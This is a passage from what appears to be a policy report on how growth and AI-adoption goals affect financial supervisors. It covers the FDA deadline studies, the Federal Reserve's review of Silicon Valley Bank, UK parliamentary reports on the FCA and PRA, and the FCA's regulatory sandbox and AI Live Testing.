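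Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, and two co-authors, Zucker and Avorn, reported in March 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had a 14% chance of later safety trouble, meaning a withdrawal or the severest type of warning label, compared with 3% for other drugs. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers, and its deputy director for drugs objected that the vast majority of approvals come at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then admitted missing four or five warnings and accused the FDA of missing many itself. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

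Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but if four of the 13 troubled drugs had actually been approved well away from a deadline, the gap would fall from about 10 percentage points to 4. The two sides also appear to have counted differently, because only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected figures were near-deadline approvals.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used a larger dataset and again linked time pressure to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected what they described as clear errors in the data, controlled for other differences between drugs, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also answered the first study, so the reply did not come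 from a neutral party. It still raises the fair objection that reviewers probably take longest over the drugs they find hardest to judge, and those drugs might cause more trouble even without a deadline.

The one undisputed result is that FDA decisions pile up before deadlines, which Carpenter and colleagues found and the FDA's own deputy director accepted. In Gujarat, auditors' readings piled up in the same way just below the legal limit. Re-checks showed that those readings were false, whereas the FDA's critics had only later warnings and withdrawals as evidence. Bunching is therefore an easy way to tell that staff are responding to a target, but someone has to check the decisions themselves to learn whether they got worse.

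A reviewer can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, but only approvals count towards an AI adoption target. An adoption target could therefore distort decisions more than a deadline does, and a supervisor working to both would face pressure from both.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners face incentives other than official targets. Silicon Valley Bank in California grew from $71 billion to $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021 and relied heavily on deposits above the deposit insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the state closed the bank the next day. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own conduct in April.

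According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, examiners saw weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 in how the bank handled the risk of rising interest rates, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. When the bank failed, they were planning to downgrade its rating on that risk. Management kept a satisfactory rating from 2017 to 2021 even though examiners repeatedly noted problems with risk management.

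Staff gave part of the explanation in interviews. They described pressure under the previous vice chair for supervision, Randal Quarles, to reduce the burden on firms, meet a higher burden of proof and show due process. The Federal Reserve found no formal policy requiring this. Staff had picked it up from internal discussions and from watching others. They delayed action to gather more evidence, and sometimes did not act at all. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, over its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

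Interviews of this kind are weak evidence of cause. The staff had just seen a bank they supervised fail, and a shift in policy was a more comfortable explanation than a mistake. Michael Barr, who led the review, had succeeded Quarles and disagreed with much of what Quarles had done. Nobody interviewed examiners at banks that survived, where the same pressure may have done no harm or may have prevented pointless findings. The reviewers conceded that the effect on this bank was "difficult to judge". The Fed had also paused examinations because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the bank was moving from one supervisory team to another while it grew. The Fed's supervision staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

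The staff's account is more credible than a general complaint about culture because they described a specific action they had dropped, which the bank's own files could confirm. Quarles had also announced years earlier that he intended to change the Fed's supervisory culture. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) quotes him as saying in 2018 that this would be "the least visible thing I do", but he has since told American Banker that the message to supervisors was never to be less assertive.

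Greg Baer, a critic of the Fed who led the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, instead pointed to "fundamental misjudgments" by the examiners, as reported in Kitco's *US Fed points finger at Trump-era rollback for SVB demise* (2023). Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared modern examination to management consulting and called for examiners to concentrate on the core financial risks that sank SVB. The Fed's list of the 31 findings still open when the bank closed gives this view some support. Judging by their titles, 13 concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity, six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest-rate risk. On this reading, the examiners were willing to criticise but often focused on the wrong faults. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) likewise recommended guidance that would make examiners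 weigh both future risks and financial indicators.

Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, commissioned another review from outside the Fed. The investigator, Stephen Scott, promised "facts, not politics", but *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical* (Campbell, 2026) reported doubts. The letter published by the Senate Banking Committee objected that Quarles had close ties to Scott's firm and had used the opening letter of one of its reports to argue for limits on supervisors' discretion. The first findings came out in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the central finding, that supervisors knew of the bank's major weaknesses at least nine months before it failed and did not act appropriately. This timing fits the earlier list of findings, in which examiners issued three urgent ones on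 31 May 2022, on the bank's board, internal audit and risk management. No enforcement action followed before the failure.

Barr's review and Bowman's agree that examiners saw the danger and held back, but the two officials drew opposite lessons. Barr blamed a lighter approach to supervision. Bowman said the findings supported a call for new reporting practices among supervisors, according to *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* (Campbell, 2026). Because the reviews agree on the hesitation despite the officials' differences, it is fairly certain that it happened, but the reason for it remains in dispute.

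The bank rotation could be a better test than more interviews. If the pressure staff described was real and widespread, the gap between Federal Reserve and state ratings of the same banks should have narrowed after 2017. Agarwal and colleagues' data end in 2010, but the rotation continued.

### The Federal Reserve's new instructions

Before 2021, staff had to infer what their leaders wanted, but the Fed has since written much of it down. In a memo sent to staff on 29 October 2025 and published in November, the Federal Reserve (2025) told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and warned them against "devoting excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation", as Newsday reported. Bowman described the change as sharpening the Fed's focus without narrowing it. Industry groups praised the change, and Barr criticised it.

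The memo reintroduced non-binding observations, a mild form of criticism that the Fed had abolished in 2013, for lesser faults. Simpson Thacher's *Fed Issues New Principles to Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities* (2025) reports that examiners should also stop giving disproportionate weight to the management and risk components of a rating. Agarwal and colleagues found the most room for leniency in the management component, so this change reduces the influence of both lenient and harsh judgements. It also reduces the influence of the component most likely to reflect a poorly governed AI model.

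An updated version followed in May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), a formal finding on safety and soundness now requires either significant actual harm to a bank's finances or a significant probability of significant harm. Enforcement action requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm". A bank that reports its own fault and promptly starts to fix it will normally receive an observation instead of a formal finding. This could help with AI because it gives banks a reason to look for faults in their models and report them, and banks usually have far better access to those models than examiners do.

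Two other provisions are riskier. Examiners should normally rely on a bank's own internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, and may not repeat the check if the audit work is satisfactory. Internal auditors work for the bank, just as Gujarat's auditors worked for the plants they measured, and the new rule discourages the kind of re-check that exposed the false readings there. The parallel is limited because large American banks have much stronger audit departments than the firms that sold cheap reports in Gujarat, and Fed examiners may do their own check where they find the auditors ineffective. But they will have fewer chances to discover that an audit department they trust is wrong.

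The Fed also encourages banks to report examiners who break the principles, either to the head of supervision at the regional Reserve Bank or to a senior official in Washington. An unfair examiner can do a bank real damage, and banks have often been afraid to complain. But a bank will use the new channel to report an examiner who criticises it too harshly, and has no reason to report one who misses a fault. An examiner who is unsure about an AI model will therefore find it safer to say nothing. The OCC and FDIC, which examine banks alongside the Fed, moved in the same direction when they finished their rule on formal findings in August 2026.

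The number of findings examiners have issued since the change would not settle whether supervision has weakened, because higher thresholds lower that number even if examiners notice as much as before. A more useful measure would combine formal findings with observations and track how many of the observations led to losses. By the time of Bowman's December 2026 testimony, the Fed was using the Silicon Valley Bank findings to restructure its supervision further, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). Each new change will make it harder to attribute a later failure to any one of them.

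### Testing examiners on AI models

Agarwal, Kandrac, Duflo, Carpenter and their co-authors measured leniency, lost staff, pay and deadlines, respectively. None of them observed examiners judging firms' AI systems at an agency told to promote AI adoption, so applying their results to AI means arguing by analogy. State examiners are the closest analogy, because they were salaried officials who appear to have been protecting something other than safety.

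Researchers could again use the rotation between state and federal examiners. Some American states compete harder than others to attract AI companies. If pressure to promote AI makes examiners more lenient, state examiners in the states that compete hardest should write fewer findings on AI than federal examiners do at the same banks, and that gap should be wider than the gap on other subjects. CAMELS ratings are too coarse to show this, so researchers would need the text of the findings, which supervisors keep confidential.

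A supervisor could also run an experiment on its own staff. It could tell a random half of its examiners that the agency will publish its progress on AI adoption, then give every examiner the same file on a lending model with a serious flaw. If the two halves recommended formal findings equally often, the agency would have some evidence that its promotion goal was not influencing its examiners. This evidence would be weaker if examiners guessed the purpose of the exercise, as many probably would. Mixing the file with routine casework would make it harder to guess.

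## Two parliamentary verdicts on Britain's financial regulators

Supervisors rarely let outsiders watch or test their examiners, but parliaments can question the supervisors' leaders. Two British parliamentary committees did so and criticised the same regulators for what look like opposite faults. In June 2025, a House of Lords committee concluded that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) were too risk-averse to serve the growth goal Parliament had given them. In January 2026, a House of Commons committee concluded that Britain's financial authorities were too passive about the risks of AI.

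The FCA sets and enforces standards of conduct for financial firms and markets. The PRA, which is part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound.

### How the goal left the law and came back

Competitiveness has had three different legal positions since Parliament passed the Financial Services and Markets Act in 2000.

| In force | Legal form | Key words |
|---|---|---|
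| 2001 to 2013 | Duty to have regard | "the desirability of maintaining the competitive position of the United Kingdom" |
| 2013 to 2023 | No general duty | None |
| From August 2023 | Secondary objective | "the international competitiveness of the economy of the United Kingdom" and "its growth in the medium to long term" |

The 2000 Act applied to a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA had to consider seven matters while pursuing its four objectives, including competitiveness and the desirability of innovation. Both reflected a worry that an over-strict regulator would drive business out of London.

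This duty was weak on paper, but politicians pressed the same point much harder. In 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that respectable companies saw the FSA as hugely inhibiting, and the FSA's chairman wrote to him to object. In its 2011 report on the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA said it had worked amid political pressure for light-touch regulation. Only one of the 61 major topics its board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the financial soundness of banks. In September 2007 depositors queued to take their money out of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that the FSA's examiners had planned to review in full only once every three years.

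In July 2010 the Treasury cited this history to explain why it wanted a new system. It saw a strong case that "excessive concern for competitiveness" had helped cause the regulatory failure by making light-touch regulation an orthodoxy. It added that a wish to support innovation had discouraged regulators from looking hard at complex new products. Parliament abolished the FSA in the Financial Services Act 2012 and gave neither of its main successors, the FCA and the PRA, a duty to consider competitiveness.

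The old duty may have deserved only a small part of the blame. Regulators in several other countries missed the same dangers under different laws. An earlier Lords inquiry had also found other causes, including the unclear division of responsibilities between the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FSA, and the failure to monitor the stability of the financial system as a whole, according to UK Parliament's *Lords publish banking supervision and regulation report* (2009). If those were the main causes, removing the duty addressed only a small part of the problem.

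Growth always remained a consideration in financial regulation. The 2012 Act created a committee at the Bank of England to guard the whole financial system, and gave it a secondary duty to support the government's economic policy, including growth. In 2019 Andrew Bailey, who then ran the FCA, warned against restoring the competitiveness duty, saying it had not worked out well for anyone, including the FSA. Two years later Parliament brought back a small part of it by requiring the PRA, when writing certain capital rules, to consider their effect on Britain's standing as a base for international banks.

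The full return came with the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. Britain had left the European Union, and its regulators were taking over rules that EU institutions used to write. Ministers argued that regulators with this much new power should also serve the wider economy. They decided against making growth a primary objective because that could have weakened the regulators' attention to safety. In 2022, the Commons Treasury Committee had backed a secondary objective for long-term growth but warned that regulators should strongly resist pressure to trade resilience for competitiveness.

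The Act requires the regulators to advance the new secondary objective only "so far as reasonably possible", "subject to aligning with relevant international standards", and while advancing their primary objectives. Suppose the FCA can choose between two ways of making lenders check their AI models, and both protect applicants equally well. It should choose the one that costs lenders less or gets a sound model to market sooner. If the cheaper method protects applicants less, the secondary objective gives the FCA no reason to prefer it. But regulators seldom know that two rules protect people equally, so much depends on how they judge uncertain differences in protection.

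In one such judgement, in July 2024, the FCA relaxed its rules for companies listed in London, so that shareholders no longer had to vote on certain large deals. It acknowledged that the new rules allowed greater risk and said they better reflected the risk appetite the economy needed. The reform began after a government-commissioned review in 2021, before the new objective existed, so the FCA might have made the same choice without that objective.

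### The Lords committee's complaint about caution

The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee's *Growing pains* (2025) followed a 13-month inquiry into the new objective. The committee, led by former Conservative minister Lord Forsyth, attributed the regulators' slow progress largely to their culture. The law firm Freshfields (2025) listed an overly risk-averse culture and disproportionate capital requirements among the main criticisms. Firms also complained of slow approvals and heavy demands for information.

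One plausible reason for such a culture is that newspapers and MPs will ask who approved a firm that later cheats its customers, while hardly anyone will know what the economy lost when the FCA turned away a good one. This reverses the pattern that Biber found in American agencies, where officials drifted towards tasks whose results outsiders could count. Which goal has the more visible results may change over time, because new firms and products stand out in calm years and failures stand out after a crisis. Parliament followed a similar cycle when it dropped the competitiveness duty soon after a crash and restored it a decade later.

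The FCA had a recent reason to be careful about authorisations. In 2016 it authorised London Capital & Finance, which collapsed in January 2019 after about 11,600 people had put £237 million into its bonds. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge, investigated the FCA's handling of the firm and found that FCA staff had looked at it too narrowly and missed signs of serious trouble. The FCA then toughened its checks on applicants. In 2022–23 about a quarter of applications ended in refusal, rejection or withdrawal. Some of the delay that firms described to the Lords therefore probably came from the FCA correcting an earlier safety failure.

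The official measure of delay was also a poor guide because it left out the time before a firm submitted its application. The law gave the FCA six months to decide on a complete application and 12 months on an incomplete one, and the FCA met these deadlines in the great majority of cases. But if a firm spent three months in preliminary talks, submitted an incomplete application and got its answer 11 months later, the FCA could still record the case as on time, even though the firm had waited 14 months.

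In July 2025 the Treasury announced that it would legislate to cut the limits to four and ten months, and the FCA adopted the shorter limits as targets without waiting for the law. Tighter deadlines could lead staff to rush doubtful cases, as critics suspected had happened at the US drug regulator. Re-checking a random sample of last-minute approvals would show whether staff had rushed them.

The Lords committee also asked the government to commission an independent study of what firms spend on complying with financial regulation and how that compares with other countries. The comparison would help to test the claim that British rules drive business away. But a study of costs alone would make every rule look like a burden, because it would leave out the losses that rules prevent. Including estimates of those losses, even rough ones, would make the figures more useful.

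The committee published formal replies from HM Treasury (2025) and the PRA (2025) on 3 September and from the FCA (2025) the next day. By the following March the government had apparently not taken up the proposal for a study, and one committee member called this enormously disappointing. The FCA sent a further update on the objective, FCA (2026), on 12 June 2026, three months after the committee finished its work on the subject. Letters like this give the FCA's leaders a recurring reason to gather evidence that they have helped growth, but the 2023 Act's ranking of the goals does not give them an equally regular occasion to explain which firms or models their staff did not examine.

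In February 2025 the same Lords committee had attacked an FCA plan to name more of the firms under investigation, and in March the FCA dropped the most disputed part. Ministers and the financial industry had also objected, so the committee was not solely responsible for the change. In January 2025 the government had removed the chair of the competition regulator after pressing regulators for ideas to promote growth. The FCA's leaders could see from this that the government wanted regulators to support growth.

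### Lord Eatwell's objection

Lord Eatwell, a Labour peer, economist and member of the committee, made one of the sharpest challenges to *Growing pains* when the House of Lords debated it on 11 March 2026. He agreed with his colleagues that risk aversion had become normal among regulators. But according to Parallel Parliament's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report) Debate* (2026), he thought it a mistake to treat growth as a question of how much risk regulators should allow. He believed that Britain lacked institutions that invest in new businesses, and that making examiners less cautious would not create them.

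Eatwell drew his evidence partly from the inquiry. Several medium-sized financial technology firms had each raised between about £35 million and £80 million to expand. All the money came from American venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, and none of the firms could raise it in Britain. Eatwell put the assets of British venture capital funds at £30–40 billion, compared with $700 billion in the United States and more than $220 billion in the European Union.

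He also argued that people were confusing two kinds of investment. Building a factory creates a new productive asset, whereas buying existing shares or houses only changes who owns them. Banks and building societies told the committee that they had invested billions in the British economy, but the amounts they claimed exceeded the country's total spending on new productive assets. When the committee heard from one major bank, its representative was asked whether it funded such assets and answered, "We don't do that". Well over 90% of mortgage lending goes on existing homes. The Bank of England told the committee that it had no data separating the two kinds of investment.

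That gap matters for measuring a regulator's contribution to growth. If the PRA loosened a capital rule and banks lent another £1 billion in mortgages, less than £100 million of that would pay for new homes, on Eatwell's figure. The PRA could truthfully report the whole £1 billion as extra lending, although most of it would add little to the country's productive capacity and might push up house prices. AI adoption figures have the same weakness, because a bank that installs a chatbot nobody uses counts as much as one that uses AI to stop fraud.

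Eatwell asked the minister whether the government accepted more systemic risk, meaning a greater danger of a system-wide financial collapse, in exchange for looser rules. He also doubted that all the existing rules reduced that danger. He said international regulators had never developed adequate tools for controlling risk across the system, so regulators had imposed many detailed requirements on individual firms. The committee saw little or no evidence of a clear relationship between those requirements and the level of systemic risk. Before 2008, people had promoted credit derivatives, a kind of insurance against loans going bad, as a way to manage systemic risk, but they became a major cause of the collapse. Eatwell asked whether the PRA's new cost-benefit unit had examined if the system was safer than in 2007.

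His position is awkward for both sides of the dispute. If much of the rulebook does little for stability, regulators could drop parts of it with little harm. If weak growth comes from a shortage of venture capital, dropping those parts will do little for growth. His evidence is stronger on the second point, though the firms that testified about funding had succeeded in raising it, and American funds are larger for many reasons. He also blamed excessive caution for the fall in banks' share of business lending, from as much as 90% in 2007 to less than 50%. Private lenders have grown in many countries since the crisis, so regulation is probably only one of the causes.

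Eatwell suggested requiring every bank with a British licence to put a tiny share of its assets into venture capital. Half a percent of each £1 trillion in bank assets would be £5 billion, about a seventh of what British venture funds then managed. Venture investments often fail, but losses on so small a share would threaten few banks. Such a rule would promote growth without asking examiners to judge risks more gently, since they would only have to check that each bank had met its quota. A government that wanted more AI in banking could similarly subsidise it or buy it directly, without involving the examiners.

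### The Commons committee's complaint about AI

The Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. It had opened its inquiry in February 2025, while the Lords inquiry was still under way. The committee concluded that all three bodies were taking a wait-and-see approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said she was not confident the financial system was ready for a major AI incident.

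The committee noted that more than 75% of British financial firms were using AI. Hong Kong's bank supervisor reported the same proportion of its banks as a success, but the committee used the figure as part of its case against the regulators, because so many firms had gone ahead without clear instructions. The figure alone supports neither view. The British figure comes from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in 2024, which 118 firms answered. The firms rated 62% of their uses of AI as having low importance and 16% as having high importance, and only 2% of uses made decisions with no human involvement. More worryingly, 46% of the firms said that they only partly understood the AI they used, often because an outside company had built it.

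The committee was worried about loan and insurance decisions that customers could not question, about AI tools that cut off disadvantaged customers, and about unregulated chatbots giving bad financial advice. It also feared that many traders' systems might react to a shock in the same way, and that too many firms depended on a few American technology companies. It made three main recommendations:

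- The Bank of England and the FCA should run stress tests designed for AI.
- The FCA should publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much senior managers must know about a system to answer for the harm it does.
- The Treasury should, also by the end of 2026, designate the AI and cloud companies on which the financial system depends as "critical third parties".

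In an ordinary stress test, the Bank of England describes a severe recession and banks estimate how much capital they would lose. In a test for AI, the scenario might instead be that a widely used model starts giving wrong answers, or that many trading systems sell the same asset at once. Firms would have to work out which of their services depend on the model, how quickly staff would notice the problem, and whether staff could do the work by hand. Supervisors would learn how many firms rely on the same supplier, which no single firm can tell them.

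In 2023 Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate critical suppliers, and the rules for using it took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had designated none, although a failure at Amazon's cloud business had disrupted several British banks in October 2025. Regulators can demand information from a designated supplier and test its resilience, but they cannot designate one themselves. So on this point the committee's charge of passivity applies mainly to the Treasury, a ministry with a strong interest in growth, rather than to the supervisors.

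The first replies were guarded. The FCA said it would consider the findings, but it had already decided against AI-specific rules because it thought the technology changes too fast. The Bank of England said it had already taken steps to assess the risks and strengthen resilience. The Treasury said it wanted to manage the risks of AI while unlocking its potential. A week after the committee reported, the FCA announced that Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, would review AI's long-term effects on ordinary customers. That was a reasonable subject, but a bank manager deciding whether to sign off a lending model in 2026 needed guidance on present duties more than an outlook for the next decade.

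### Whether the two verdicts conflict

The Lords found the regulators too cautious, and the Commons found that they did too little. Both can be true of a regulator whose staff mainly want to avoid blame. Staff risk criticism if they approve an unusual firm that fails or publish detailed AI guidance that turns out to be wrong. It is safer to ask the firm for another document or to repeat that existing rules already cover AI.

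The FCA's guidance could therefore satisfy both committees. If banks do not know what a manager must check, some may hold back a useful model and others may go ahead and check too little. The guidance could, for example, clearly require a manager to see test results for each group of applicants and to be able to switch the model off. This would help the careful banks to proceed and force the careless ones to do more work. In the multitask model, writing that guidance is a single activity that serves both promotion and safety.

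Stress tests and faster approvals are harder to combine because both need the same few people who understand technology. Parliament could resolve that conflict by paying for more specialists, which neither a secondary objective nor a critical committee can provide.

There is also a direct disagreement about how much failure to tolerate. In January 2025 Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, answered the prime minister's request for ideas on growth by asking for a shared understanding of how many failures would be tolerable if regulators took more risks. The request was sensible because an examiner told to accept more risk will do so only if somebody defends the decision later. A committee that blames the FCA for the first bad AI lending decision would teach FCA staff to avoid risk.

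The dates count somewhat against another explanation, that the growth objective itself made the regulators passive about AI. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked firms for views on AI regulation in October 2022, ten months before the objective took effect. Most respondents opposed a special legal definition of AI, and the regulators proposed no new rules when they published a summary of the responses in October 2023. The preference for existing rules was thus already forming before August 2023, although the government was already pressing for a "pro-innovation" approach to AI by then. The PRA had also published principles in May 2023 for how large banks should manage the risk of faulty models, including AI models, so the Commons committee's description fits the PRA's work on banks less well than the FCA's on consumers.

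### What the committees could see

Both committees relied on written submissions and on witnesses who volunteered or accepted an invitation. Regulated firms and their trade bodies gave the Lords the most evidence. They know best how long an application took and what a rule costs, but they have little reason to mention faults that supervisors missed. The same is true of the American banks that can now report examiners to the Federal Reserve.

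The choice of witnesses can also make a problem look more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 firms apply for authorisation and 50 suffer a serious delay. If one in five of the delayed firms gives evidence, and one in 100 of the others, the committee will hear from ten delayed firms and about ten others. About half the evidence will describe serious delays, although only 5% of applicants had one.

In November 2024 the all-party parliamentary group on investment fraud and fairer financial services, an informal group of MPs and peers, reported on the FCA after collecting testimony from about 175 people, including victims of investment scandals and current and former FCA employees. The group wrote that people saw the regulator as "incompetent at best, dishonest at worst", and as slow to act against wrongdoing. The FCA rejected that description. These witnesses were no more representative than the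 firms that spoke to the Lords, since satisfied customers had little reason to come forward. But both sets of witnesses complained of slowness, the firms in approvals and the group's witnesses in enforcement. Because their interests are opposed, their agreement is better evidence than either set of testimony alone.

Parliamentarians have interests of their own. Eatwell opened the speech by declaring a post as a non-executive director of Unity Trust Bank, though members with such experience often understand the evidence best. Limited access is a larger obstacle, because the 2000 Act restricts what regulators may disclose about individual firms. Neither committee could follow one AI model from a bank's proposal through examination to a finding. They heard the regulators' leaders describe a culture and firms describe its effects, but did not see examiners make a decision.

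Gloster's inquiry into London Capital & Finance went further, because it could read the FCA's internal records and interview the staff involved, but it covered only one failed firm. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament and audits the FCA, could apply a similar method to randomly chosen cases. It could take 100 authorisations and 100 examinations from before August 2023 and the same number from after, and ask independent specialists to judge them with the dates removed. If decisions after the change were faster and the specialists found no more missed faults, the growth objective would have done little harm to safety in those cases. If examinations of AI models had become shorter and missed more, the Treasury Committee's worry would have much better support than any witness could give.

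## Innovation offices, sandboxes and AI guidance at financial regulators

Many financial regulators assign their promotion work to an innovation office, whose staff help firms work out how existing rules apply to a particular product. Neither British committee could observe this contact. Many of these offices also run a sandbox, where a firm can try its product on real customers within agreed limits. The FCA opened the first sandbox in 2016, and more than 50 countries have since introduced them. The FCA's sandbox grew out of Project Innovate, which it launched in October 2014 to help new financial technology (fintech) firms understand its rules, according to the Global Entrepreneurship Network's *FCA Regulatory sandbox*.

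### From application to exit

Suppose a start-up has built an AI model that decides who gets small loans and wants to test it in Britain. Under the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, it submits a form and a testing plan. The sandbox team takes two to three weeks to check whether it qualifies, and a panel of senior FCA staff usually decides within another eight to 12 weeks. The start-up must show that its product is genuinely new, that customers would benefit and that it needs a regulator's involvement. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* also cover the start-up's safeguards for customers. Rejected firms cannot appeal.

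An accepted firm has about four weeks to settle the details with a case officer. A start-up without a licence must also apply to the FCA's authorisations staff for a restricted one that covers only what the test requires. For example, the licence might let it lend no more than £500 each to 300 people. The test normally lasts about six months, and the sandbox team monitors it closely. A firm that already has a licence can therefore expect to finish its test nine or ten months after applying.

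The firm then has three months to send the FCA a report on the results. If the test went well, the start-up can apply to have the restrictions lifted and become a fully authorised firm. The case officer's job ends there, and the FCA's ordinary supervisors take over. In recent years they have watched some newly authorised firms more closely than others. A bank that was already authorised keeps its existing supervisors.

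The published steps don't include a handover from the case officer to those supervisors. The FCA says it may share a firm's proposal internally so that the right experts can answer the firm's questions. A supervisor who wanted to know how the lending model behaved on its first 300 customers could presumably ask for the final report, but only if they knew it existed.

A sandbox protects firms partly by limiting the regulator's power to punish them. When the FCA first published its sandbox plans, it proposed to give authorised firms confidence that it would not later take enforcement action over their testing, according to the Financial Reporter's *FCA reveals plans for 'regulatory sandbox'*. The protection covered only the test, not what the firm did afterwards. If a test involves a few hundred people and has agreed safeguards, the FCA probably gives up little in return for seeing a product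 early.

### Testing AI in live use

The FCA extended the approach in 2025 with AI Live Testing, for firms with an AI system close to release. Ed Towers, who heads the FCA's data science unit, wrote that building trust was integral to speeding up AI adoption (Towers, 2026). The FCA reviews how the firm plans to test and monitor the system, and whether the plan deals with the main risks. The firm then runs the system in the market and measures how it performs. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing revised terms of reference*, the firm and the FCA evaluate the findings together, and the FCA may ask to see monitoring data.

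This way, the FCA learns a lot about a firm's reasoning but less about its model. Because the firm runs the tests, a fault it does not measure may go unnoticed. CFPB examiners, by contrast, found unfair credit card models by building alternative models themselves. The FCA has hired a technical partner, Advai, which may help it understand firms' models better.

The first firms joined the FCA's testing programme in October 2025. The second group began testing in April 2026 and includes Barclays, UBS, part of Lloyds Banking Group and the credit reference company Experian, according to FCA (2026). An evaluation is due in early 2027. The FCA also reported a 49% rise in applications to its sandbox and its advice service for innovators. Applications are much easier to count than the faults that supervisors find using what they learned from the testing.

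Firms and other organisations had described many such faults when the FCA consulted on the scheme. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) draws on 67 responses, 15 of them from regulated firms. Respondents warned that a model can behave quite differently in use than in validation, and that its performance becomes erratic as live data moves away from the training data. They disagreed about whether anyone can adequately validate the most capable models. Suppliers sometimes cannot or will not explain their algorithms or the known biases in their data, and firms wanted to know what their own duties were in that case. An examiner could ask a bank about most of these points.

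But respondents also wanted the FCA to keep the scheme separate from its supervision of firms, and a few asked for a safe harbour, meaning some protection for firms that disclose failures. Their position is understandable, because a bank that discovers its model wrongly rejects disabled customers will hesitate to tell a team that reports to the bank's supervisor. But if the FCA separates the two completely, its supervisors learn nothing from the scheme. In its April 2025 proposal, the FCA had offered firms "regulatory comfort" while also hoping that the work would inform supervision, and these aims are in tension.

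The respondents' request for anonymised case studies suggests a compromise. The FCA could tell every supervisor what went wrong with a model and how the bank noticed, without naming the bank. Supervisors would then know what to look for at other firms, but they would learn nothing about the bank itself, which could matter if the bank did not fix the fault.

### What researchers have measured

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of the FCA's sandbox, found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering and that their probability of raising any rose by 50%. If 20 of every 100 similar firms would have raised money without entering, about 30 would do so after entry. Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

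Because the FCA chooses promising firms for its sandbox, simply comparing them with other firms would have been misleading. Firms entered in groups at different dates, so Cornelli and colleagues compared those already inside with those that had yet to enter. This removes much of the difference in quality but does less to remove bias from timing, since a firm might apply just as it gets ready to grow, and would then have raised more money with or without the sandbox.

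An earlier version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, gave two explanations for the effect: entry gave investors information about a firm that they could not easily find themselves, and it reduced the cost or uncertainty of dealing with regulation.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, looked beyond the firms that the FCA accepted into its sandbox. They found positive spillovers for the wider industry, where they mainly asked whether more start-ups enter. If they are right, comparing sandbox firms with their competitors understates the sandbox's effect on the industry, because the competitors benefit too.

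None of these measures of money and entry records harm to customers. A lender that misleads its borrowers can raise capital, file patents and survive for years. London Capital & Finance, which had no connection to the sandbox, attracted money easily before it collapsed. Good results on funding therefore show that the FCA's scheme works as promotion, but not whether it makes the firms safer or the FCA better at supervising them.

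Studying later harm would be difficult because serious cases are rare. If 2% of new fintech firms faced enforcement action within five years and the sandbox halved that risk, 200 sandbox firms would have two cases instead of four, a difference that chance could easily produce. Complaints and compensation payments are more common and would give a clearer answer. The FCA could compare firms that its panel only just accepted with those it only just rejected. These two groups would be more alike than any that an outside researcher could put together.

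### When acceptance looks like approval

If investors read acceptance into the sandbox as a sign of quality, customers may too. The political economists Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska use the term "riskwashing" for when a regulator's involvement makes a product look safer than anyone has shown it to be. The FCA seems aware of this danger, since it tells firms not to apply if they are seeking endorsement. But it cannot stop investors or customers from treating acceptance as an endorsement, and part of the funding effect that Cornelli and colleagues found may depend on investors doing so.

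The CFPB faced this problem with Payactiv, a company that lets workers draw wages before payday. In December 2020 the CFPB issued an order confirming that one version of the service did not count as credit under federal lending law. In October 2021 a group of 96 organisations and individuals, including consumer and civil rights bodies, urged the CFPB to treat such products as credit (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order*, 2022). By June 2022 the CFPB was considering withdrawing the order because, it said, Payactiv had wrongly suggested in public that the CFPB endorsed it. Payactiv then asked the CFPB to end the order so that the company could change its fees.

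One company's publicity shows that a firm has a commercial reason to present a narrow legal decision as a general approval, and that the regulator may find out only after customers have seen the claim. A single case is weak evidence of how often this happens.

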